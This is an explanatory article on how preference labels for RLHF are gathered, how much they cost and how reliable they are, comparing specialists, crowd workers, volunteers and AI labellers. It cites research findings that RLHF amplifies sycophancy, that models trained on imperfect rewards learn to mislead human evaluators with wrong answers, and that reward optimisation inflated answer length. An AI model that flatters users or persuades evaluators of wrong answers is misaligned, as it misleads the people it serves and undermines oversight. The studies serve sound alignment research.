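# Replacing expert labellers in RLHF: crowd workers, semi-automated pipelines and AI feedback

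## How preference labels train a model, and why technical ones are costly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they choose. Researchers used the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, then on text summaries, and in 2022 OpenAI applied it to a general-purpose assistant. Almost anyone can compare answers to everyday requests, but comparing computer code or answers in mathematics, science or medicine requires experts in the subject. These experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another, so developers have tried to use fewer of them, or none.

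How well a cheaper judgement can replace an expert's depends on what training does with it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better one. The labeller is the person or system that assigns the label. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs and is much quicker than making 36 separate comparisons.

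OpenAI used the pairs to train another network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The labellers preferred a model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

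Turning comparisons into scores takes a rule, and the usual one is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters; adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

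loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 3 adds 0.05 to the sum. A tie adds 0.69, and a gap of 3 in the wrong direction adds 3.05. A wrong label therefore has the strongest effect on the reward model when the model had ordered the pair correctly by a wide gap.

Training a model only to maximise the reward model's score would work poorly, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those in its training data. OpenAI therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model diverges from its starting point.

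*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the loss above but replaces each score with a multiple of log(p_new/p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give the answer. Training then directly raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so bad labels harm the model under DPO as they do when a separate reward model is used.

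### Agreement between labellers

Most pairs have no known true label, so researchers measure agreement, the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Agreement was 72.6% among the contractors who labelled OpenAI's training data.

Some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two labellers who each choose answer A half the time would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, with both choosing A for a quarter of the pairs and both choosing B for another quarter. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

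Two labellers can agree by chance much more than half the time. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subject to grade search results. When asked whether a document fully resolved the query, the contractors answered yes 11.8% of the time. Two people answering yes at random at that rate would agree on 79% of documents. Kappa, in a version for more than two labellers, was 0.41. The contractors' grades also implied a preference between two lists of results. Pairs of contractors agreed on that preference 72.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

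Agreement figures for chatbot answers are similar. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs, two people to a pair, with "no preference" as an option. They gave the same label 59% of the time, and weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.40. The tasks differ too much to rank the two groups, but people with degrees clearly still disagree. The format of the question also matters, because the same people mostly disagreed about different items when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5.

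Agreement between labellers does not measure their accuracy. Two labellers who each pick the better answer 89% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on about 80% of pairs, but so could two labellers who both favour long answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev found something similar when they derived labels from small language models, of up to 8 billion parameters, by checking which answer each model assigned the higher probability. Most pairs of models, usually two versions of the same model, had a weighted kappa above 0.8, but their match with the human labels was only moderate. These models are weak by current standards, but consistency does not prove correctness in larger models either.

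### Random and systematic error

Random errors are labelling mistakes that point in no particular direction, such as when a labeller misreads, gets tired or clicks the wrong button. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 95% of the time, and a random quarter of the labels are flipped. The labels then favour A 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from log(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, to log(0.725/0.275), about 1.0. A still scores higher, and random flips would reverse the order only if they affected more than half the labels.

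Experiments mostly support this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 0.843 with clean labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a run in which noise had changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results followed the same trend as with clean labels, but less closely, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

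Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels at random in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 training pairs on which researchers and labellers had agreed only 63% of the time. For a small reward model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were flipped. For a larger one, it halved at about 33%. (In the 95% example above, it would halve at 15%.) Yet with 10% of labels flipped, the small model's accuracy at ranking test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would barely notice the errors.

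The effect also depended on which pairs were mislabelled. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps between answers, the signal nearly disappeared, but when the 30% with the largest gaps were flipped, most of it remained. This is a problem for technical data, where labellers presumably make most of their mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. The label errors also strengthened the scores' preference for length, even though the errors themselves had no consistent direction. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

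Systematic error favours the same feature every time. Suppose 70% of labellers miss the mistake in a polished, confidently worded answer and prefer it to a correct answer in plain prose. The correct answer then wins 30% of comparisons, and its fitted gap is log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85, when it should be positive. Ten times as many labels from the same kind of labeller would only make the estimate of −0.85 more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) also distinguishes independent errors centred on the true preference, which fade as data accumulates, from a persistent shift in one direction, which does not. The paper suggests that stress among labellers could cause such a shift, but this is still a hypothesis.

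In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They assume unlimited data and a formula that fits the labellers' preferences exactly, which rules out noise as the cause. They prove that the reward model still gives agreement a higher average score than correction whenever the labellers' preferences, measured in log odds, favour agreement on average.

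They also had public reward models score replies to questions in which the user suggests a false answer. Each question had 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies to those questions made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies, which shows that optimising against a biased score amplifies the bias. The experiment didn't examine the labels used to train the reward models, so it doesn't settle how much of the bias came from labellers.

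### Why technical answers are hard to label

RLHF relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one long before they could write the good one. Lambert calls this one of the method's core intuitions in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook. It seems right for a poem or a polite email, but for technical work it holds only if the labeller does some of the work. The labeller has to run the code, including on awkward inputs, or follow the derivation line by line, or look up the trial behind a claim about a drug.

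A labeller who doesn't check the answers still has to choose one, and can judge only by surface features such as fluency, so a fluent wrong answer looks right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted people's judgement of whether an answer contained errors, which is worse, because technical labels are meant to catch errors.

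Training then teaches the model to exploit this weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models on question answering and programming with an imperfect reward, and the models became better at persuading human evaluators even with wrong answers. Models rewarded only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, were correct more often. Evaluators' approval of these models rose only slightly or even fell, but the evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than under the imperfect reward. Labels from people who can't check the answers may therefore do more harm than random errors would, because they reward the mistakes those people can't see.

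Asking labellers to justify their choices is a weak safeguard. Wu had 50 people recruited online compare chatbot answers, then on some trials showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials, and many explained what was good about the answer they had rejected. A programmer who had just run both answers would probably notice the switch, but the result suggests that written reasons are poor evidence that a labeller checked the answers.

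### What expert labels cost

Here, a specialist is a labeller chosen for a relevant degree, job experience or language skill. Schmidt and colleagues paid specialists $35 an hour to grade search results, required at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, and had three people review each item. The illustration below applies their pay rate and panel size to technical answers, and assumes that checking two answers properly takes 15 minutes.

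| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.25 hours × $35 | $8.75 |
| One pair, three labellers | 3 × $8.75 | $26.25 |
| 10,000 pairs | 10,000 × $26.25 | $262,500 |

That is 7,500 hours of work, or about four people for a year. The total depends heavily on the assumption of 15 minutes per label. At two minutes, it drops to $35,000. A labeller paid per label might not run the code, partly because working faster earns more per hour. At 15 minutes per label, a dataset as large as HH-RLHF would cost around $4.2 million. The rate of $35 an hour is surely too low for a practising doctor.

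A majority vote among the three labellers reduces random error. If each label is right 72.5% of the time, as in the example with a quarter of labels flipped, the majority is right 81% of the time. But voting makes a shared mistake more likely, so paying for more labellers helps only when they can check the answers. If each labeller has a 70% chance of choosing the polished wrong answer, a majority of three chooses it 78% of the time.

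The sum also leaves out recruitment, quality control and a vendor's margin. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. He expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Buyers also have to reserve mathematics and coding labellers weeks ahead. Preference pairs work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer with a new model may need to buy new data.

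Developers have four main substitutes for expert labellers. They can use crowd workers, recruited through an open online platform without proof of subject knowledge, and hope that having many labellers makes up for their lack of expertise. They can use automatic checks where the subject allows it. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that a correct solution to a mathematics problem can serve as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, with no labeller needed. They can use AI feedback, meaning labels or scores from a language model; training on these is called RLAIF. Or they can combine people and models, for instance by having a model label everything and sending specialists only the pairs it is likely to get wrong.

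## Specialists hired through vendors: HelpSteer3

All four approaches reduce the use of specialist labour, so it helps to know what specialists deliver. AI companies publish little about the preference data they buy. One exception is HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 40,476 preference pairs that the chip maker NVIDIA released in March 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. The accompanying paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), describes how NVIDIA made the dataset and includes the guidelines that the labellers followed.

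### How NVIDIA collected the labels

NVIDIA took prompts that real users had typed into chatbots. For each prompt, it collected one answer from each of two models, out of 17 that were popular in August 2024. The labellers came from Scale AI, one of the largest sellers of AI training data, and Translated, a translation company.

| Subset | Pairs | Vendor | Requirement for labellers | Weighted kappa after clean-up |
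|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | No particular expertise | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering, mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Scale AI | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, but many of them were not specialists. The STEM and code subsets, which matter most here, make up about a third of the pairs. About 86% of the STEM labellers were in the United States, Britain or Canada. A quarter of the code labellers were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt.

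Three to five people independently labelled each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so labellers had to prefer one answer unless they thought neither was valid. They also wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. Both vendors took steps to enforce this, though hidden use of AI is hard to rule out.

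The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. People labelling code also had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. The published guidelines don't mention running the code. They also required labellers to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so HelpSteer3 provides no evidence of how well doctors would label.

The paper gives no price. At the earlier estimate of $26.25 a pair, the STEM and code pairs would cost about $360,000. The real figure could be much lower, because Scale AI considers local living costs when it sets pay.

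### What the clean-up does to agreement

NVIDIA discarded any pair that at least one person had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three labels closest to one another. If those three differed by more than 2, it dropped the pair. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Pairs with a final label of 0 stayed in the public release, but NVIDIA did not train reward models on them.

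Suppose five people label a pair −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The filter keeps the closest three labels, −2, −2 and −1, and drops those of the two people who disagreed. The average of the three, −1.67, rounds to −2, so the released label marks the first answer as better. The average of all five labels is 0, so without the filter this pair would have counted as a tie and stayed out of training.

A pair with five labels always passes the test, because at least three of the five must fall on the same side of zero, and labels on the same side never differ by more than 2. The rule can drop only pairs with three or four labels, such as one labelled −2, −2 and +2.

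The weighted kappa of 0.89 for the whole dataset describes the labels that survived this process. Weighted kappa can be written as

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two labels on the same pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Even random labels would get a high weighted kappa after the clean-up. If three people each pick one of the six values at random, there are 216 possible combinations, and the rule keeps only the 60 in which the labels differ by 2 or less. In 54 of those, all three labels favour the same response. The average squared difference between labels on the same pair is 1.47, compared with 8.6 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.83. With five random labels per pair, the rule would drop nothing and kappa would be slightly higher.

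A kappa of 0.89 shows only that the three labels kept for each pair rarely conflict. Real labels are much better than random ones, but the kappa can't show how much better. It also doesn't show that specialists agree more than other people, since the STEM and code figures are almost identical to the general one.

The HelpSteer3 paper reports no agreement figure from before the clean-up, but two papers on its predecessor do. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used the same scale and almost the same filter on general prompts, with labellers from Scale AI. Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels, 0.843 after the filter and 0.878 after ties were also removed. The filter dropped 10% of the pairs, whereas with three random labels per pair they would have lost 72%. The raw figure better reflects how much people agreed, and it is moderate, like the figures for chatbot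 answers in the previous section.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people in the United States score the answers separately. The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guidelines, reviewed every label at least twice, removed labellers who often disagreed with the rest and kept only the three closest scores for each answer. Dropping the most disputed pairs raised it to 0.791. Because these steps overlapped, we can't tell how much of the increase came from better labelling and how much from removing disagreement. In total, NVIDIA and its vendor discarded about half of the labels. If NVIDIA paid for those too, each usable label cost about twice the listed price.

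*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the HelpSteer2 scores, including those that NVIDIA had discarded. On 24% of pairs, labellers favoured different answers, at least one of them by a clear margin. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 44% of them, formatting in 32%, errors in the answers in 24% and an ambiguous prompt in 22%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from taste or unclear requests rather than from labellers' mistakes. But HelpSteer2 has no prompts containing code, because its labellers couldn't judge them, and errors probably matter more in technical pairs.

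When a pair of answers is technical, the labellers who disagree with the majority may be the ones who found the bug. In the earlier example, 70% of labellers miss the mistake in a polished answer. If each pair gets three labels, and every label is a firm 2 or 3 in one direction or the other, the filter keeps a pair only when all three labellers agree. Out of 100 such pairs, it would drop 63, keep 34 with the wrong label and keep 3 with the right one. A majority vote would give 78 wrong labels and 22 right ones. The filter leaves fewer wrong labels, but it raises their share from 78% to 92%, and all of them are unanimous.

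### Differences between the two vendors

Scale AI's labels for HelpSteer3 have two peaks, near −2 and +2, while Translated's have a single peak near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its labellers, deliberately or not, to give firm verdicts, while Translated's labellers hedge. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts that Translated labelled may be easier, so two models' answers would differ less in quality. These prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when models were weaker and users may have asked simpler questions.

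NVIDIA's own data fits neither explanation completely:

| Data | Vendor | Main source of prompts | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and STEM | Scale AI | WildChat, a newer collection | Near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

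Both patterns appear in the labels from Scale AI and in the labels for ShareGPT prompts, so neither the vendor nor the prompt source can fully explain the difference. Perhaps code is a special case, because one program often works and the other doesn't, or perhaps Scale AI changed its instructions between the two projects. Giving the same pairs to both vendors would help find the cause, but the paper reports no such test.

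The difference affects training because NVIDIA multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. A pair labelled "much better" therefore counts three times as much as one labelled "slightly better". If one vendor's labellers use stronger labels for the same difference in quality, their pairs will have more influence on the reward model.

### What the reward models learned

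NVIDIA trained reward models on different parts of the data, starting each time from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The best scores were 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which both test whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The top reward models in the papers that introduced these tests had reached 70.1% and 64.3%. Newer models have passed NVIDIA's 2025 results. NVIDIA reached 85.5% and 78.6% with models that write a critique before giving a score, averaging the scores from 32 attempts, though even one attempt takes over 100 times as much computation. Later in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on data labelled jointly by people and models, also beat NVIDIA's first pair of scores.

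The 82.4% on RM-Bench comes from a model trained only on the multilingual pairs, whose labellers qualified through language skills. What NVIDIA calls the English model, trained on the general, STEM and code pairs, scored the 73.7% on JudgeBench. The English model was slightly better on the mathematics and code in RM-Bench, but worse overall because it was more biased towards long answers. It chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long and the correct one short. The multilingual model was right 78.3% of the time in the second case.

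The preference for length was already in the labels. Preferred answers were 8.7% longer than rejected ones in the general subset, 10.6% longer in STEM and 19.4% longer in code, but only 3.6% longer in the multilingual subset. Some of this difference is legitimate, since a more complete answer is often longer and the code guidelines asked for comments. The guidelines also told labellers to favour the shorter of two equally good answers.

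Reinforcement learning then amplified this slight preference for longer answers. NVIDIA used the English reward model to train a chatbot and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers. The chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0. The average length of its answers more than tripled, from about 3,000 characters to over 10,000, although the preferred answers in the training pairs were at most a fifth longer than the others. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the chatbot added a guide to the notation, an explanation of its choices and tips for composing. NVIDIA suggests, perhaps rightly, that beginners would welcome the extra material and that other users can skip it.

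A reward model trained only on the code labels also did surprisingly badly on JudgeBench's coding questions, scoring 54.8% where guessing would get 50%. One trained only on the STEM pairs scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues think this is because the benchmark rewards only correct code, while their labellers also weighed comments and style. If so, the engineers may have followed their instructions well and still produced poor data for teaching a model to recognise correct programs. A developer who wants labels that reflect correctness has to ask for them, and testing the code may be a cheaper way to get them.

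### The market for specialists in 2026

NVIDIA's researchers argue that difficult prompts need labellers with deep expertise. They considered having language models act as specialists, but knew of no evidence on how well such models label compared with real specialists. They based their argument instead on the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists despite having the strongest models. This shows that expert work was worth paying for, but not that expert preference labels were. HelpSteer3 doesn't show this either, because it doesn't compare specialists, other people and AI labellers on the same pairs. A later fixed-budget study examines the separate question of how much performance HelpSteer3's labels give per dollar.

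Developers kept buying training data from specialists. Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to produce such data, raised $750 million in November at a $20 billion valuation (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). In August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. That is about $133 each a day, or less than an hour and a half of work at the average rate of $95 an hour that Mercor's chief executive quoted in September 2025.

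The Information obtained some of Mercor's accounts, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises its report. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a client spends about $1.50 for every dollar a specialist earns.

Hourly rates vary widely. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Business Insider reported in November 2025 that a Mercor project paid $16 an hour, although some of the company's contractors had earned up to $60 on earlier projects. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median rates that platforms advertise to US residents. On December 4, 2026, its figures for law, medicine and finance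 ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These are advertised rates for jobs that may differ greatly, so they don't show what a particular specialist earns.

Even so, they change the earlier cost estimate. If three labellers each spend 15 minutes on a pair, that pair costs $18 at $24 an hour and $300 at $400 an hour. Ten thousand pairs at the higher rate would cost $3 million in pay, or about $4.5 million with a margin like Mercor's.

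Much of this money now pays for work other than comparing two answers. Josh Dzieza described this work in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and *New York Magazine*, which later appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote prompts, then an ideal answer to each, then a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Dzieza links the change to the success of models at programming, where a computer can test whether code works. A computer can't test a financial analysis in the same way, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes one good.

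The same feature shows how unstable the work can be. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya had to install monitoring software, and her managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Such workers have little chance to learn a client's standards, which probably hurts quality, though there is little public evidence of this. Reporters have written much more about pay and security than about the accuracy of the labels. NVIDIA disclosed that half of the HelpSteer2 labels were discarded, which is still one of the more useful figures.

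The best-documented failure is a security breach in spring 2026, when attackers planted malicious code in an update to LiteLLM, an open-source project that Mercor used. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), and had not resumed it by late July. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material and counts at least seven class-action lawsuits. Some plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of giving clients data from its monitoring of contractors, and of using recorded job interviews to train AI. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights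 Resource Centre. Vendors hold information about their workers and their clients' training methods, so a breach at one vendor can affect several AI developers.

Mercor is also investing in a possible substitute for its own contractors. In July it bought Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Deeptune builds simulated software environments where a model can learn by attempting tasks, with less need for a person to judge each result.

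## Crowd workers and volunteers: HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant

In 2022 and 2023, before developers spent this heavily on specialists, people who were not chosen for their subject knowledge produced two large public preference datasets. Anthropic paid crowd workers to produce HH-RLHF, and volunteers built OpenAssistant Conversations.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowd workers compared replies from Anthropic's language models. Each worker chatted with a model about any subject and saw two possible replies at every turn. In the helpfulness task, the worker picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. In the harmlessness task, the worker tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful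 reply. Workers also marked how strong their preference was. Anthropic threw out the weakest preferences, which left about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Anthropic recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid by the task for small online jobs. From the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had produced about 80% of the data, it kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It didn't select anyone for the accuracy of their labels, because it expected people who wrote well to judge answers well too, and writing was easier to spot-check. The regular group grew to about 30 people. Most of those who answered a survey had a degree, but Anthropic hadn't asked for one in any particular subject.

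Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. Anthropic hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking. A page of detailed instructions asked workers to fact-check specific claims and never to reward a falsehood, but Bai and colleagues didn't expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have found by clicking them.

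The 63% agreement between researchers and workers comes from about 320 pairs. If chance agreement is 50%, a rate of 63% gives a kappa of only 0.26. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set. Other teams have since relabelled parts of HH-RLHF with help from AI.

The largest reward model trained on these labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This could be because many of the workers' errors were random and averaged out in training. But in its three most confident mistakes on a separate test, the model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. One of the polished answers gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270, which is a majority of the actual 538. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, so it may have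 been too unlike the training data.

Anthropic also tried having workers review one another's conversations. Agreement between the reviewer and the original worker was a poor guide to quality, because workers who raised difficult subjects got lower scores when the replies were harder to tell apart. A developer who dropped everyone with low agreement would lose some of the people asking the hardest questions, which would make a technical dataset worse.

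### OpenAssistant's volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the questions and nearly all the answers. The project produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Several volunteers could answer the same question, and others then ranked the answers.

OpenAssistant put more effort into checking contributions than Anthropic had. Under its published settings, three volunteers reviewed each message, and each answer had to appear in three rankings. Contributors earned points when others ranked their answers highly, and moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users who attracted the most complaints. They also banned people they caught pasting in ChatGPT's answers, which happens in paid crowd work too.

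OpenAssistant merged conflicting rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method compares the answers two at a time and counts how many people preferred each answer in each pair. It then accepts these results one at a time, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that would contradict the ones already accepted. Contradictions can arise even when every volunteer is consistent. If three people rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

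The guidelines told volunteers to research facts and to skip rating an answer they couldn't verify. They also told volunteers to rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer, whereas Anthropic's reward model had done the reverse in its worst mistakes. It is harder to establish how closely volunteers followed this advice.

Training on the rankings had mixed results. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF scored 1,068 on a chess-style rating scale, compared with 979 for a version trained only by imitation, with a language model judging the answers. But on HumanEval, a programming test that runs the code, the score fell from 20% to 15%. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was that volunteers had ranked answers written by people, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked the model's own. At Anthropic, by contrast, RLHF with crowd workers' labels improved the programming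 scores of models already trained on code, presumably by making them better at following instructions. The two projects used different models and methods, so the labels may not explain the difference.

### The arithmetic of voting

Anthropic collected one label per pair and left the averaging to the reward model, while OpenAssistant merged several opinions before training. As the earlier examples showed, merging makes a label worse when most labellers miss the mistake. Suppose three labellers are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is then right with probability

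p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For p = 0.7, the sum is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For p = 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

| Number of labellers | Majority correct if each is right 70% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
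| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |

With fluent but wrong technical answers, eleven opinions can be worse than one.

Assuming that labellers make errors independently is also optimistic. Suppose a fifth of pairs contain a mistake that no labeller spots, so they all choose the wrong response, and each labeller is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of three is now right 77% of the time, and adding more labellers cannot raise that above 80%.

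### Finding and weighting the better workers

A vendor can screen specialists by degree or job history. On a crowd platform, workers usually take a short test instead before they start. Developers can then mix questions with known answers into the tasks and remove workers who get too many wrong.

If several people label each item, a developer can also estimate how reliable each worker is without knowing any of the answers. The classic method comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979:

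1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the accurate workers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

In a simple version with two options, a worker with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4. If one 90% worker disagrees with two 60% workers, the 90% worker outweighs them by 2.2 to 0.8. With these three workers, a plain majority would be right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each type of label, which helps with workers who, for example, approve nearly everything.

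The method can fail on technical work. With two options, workers who are right 40% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as workers who are right 60% of the time, so the labels alone can't distinguish the two groups. With the 40% group, the method would start from the majority vote, settle on the wrong answers and give the least weight to whoever had noticed the bug. Known-answer questions can fix this, but somebody who understands the subject has to write them.

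### A careful crowd against GPT-4

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, tested most of these techniques together. They objected that earlier comparisons between crowds and language models had used crowds badly, for instance by relying on Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which Anthropic had also required and which they describe as ineffective. Their 415 workers passed a paid test, then sorted 3,177 pieces of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as method and finding. Twenty people labelled each piece on each of two versions of the website. A biomedical expert supplied the correct answers.

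The researchers released the work in batches. After each batch, they compared workers' labels for ten abstracts with one researcher's labels, looked for other suspicious patterns and removed people who seemed careless. On the better of the two websites, they excluded more than a third of the workers.

| Method, with the better website | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, all workers | 44.2% |
| Majority vote, removed workers excluded | 49.0% |
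| Simple Dawid–Skene, removed workers excluded | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.6% |
| Simple Dawid–Skene with GPT-4 as an extra worker | 87.5% |

Weighting made a large difference here, but it depended on removing the careless workers. With them left in, the same method reached only 51.7%. A different method, designed to detect spammers, reached 79.8% without removing anyone.

The combined score was higher than GPT-4's because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. It also beat the 85.9% scored by a doctoral student in informatics who knew the task well. But only two of the eight ways of merging labels improved on GPT-4 alone. Adding GPT-4 to a plain majority vote gave 58.3%, far worse than using GPT-4 alone. He and colleagues needed the expert's answers to find out which methods worked, so a developer without such answers could easily have chosen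 a bad one.

The crowd workers cost $4,508, including the qualifying test, and GPT-4 cost $122. Each human label cost about 3.5 cents, far less than the $8.75 estimated earlier for a specialist's label. But each one took only seconds, and sorting sentences is much easier than deciding which of two programs is better.

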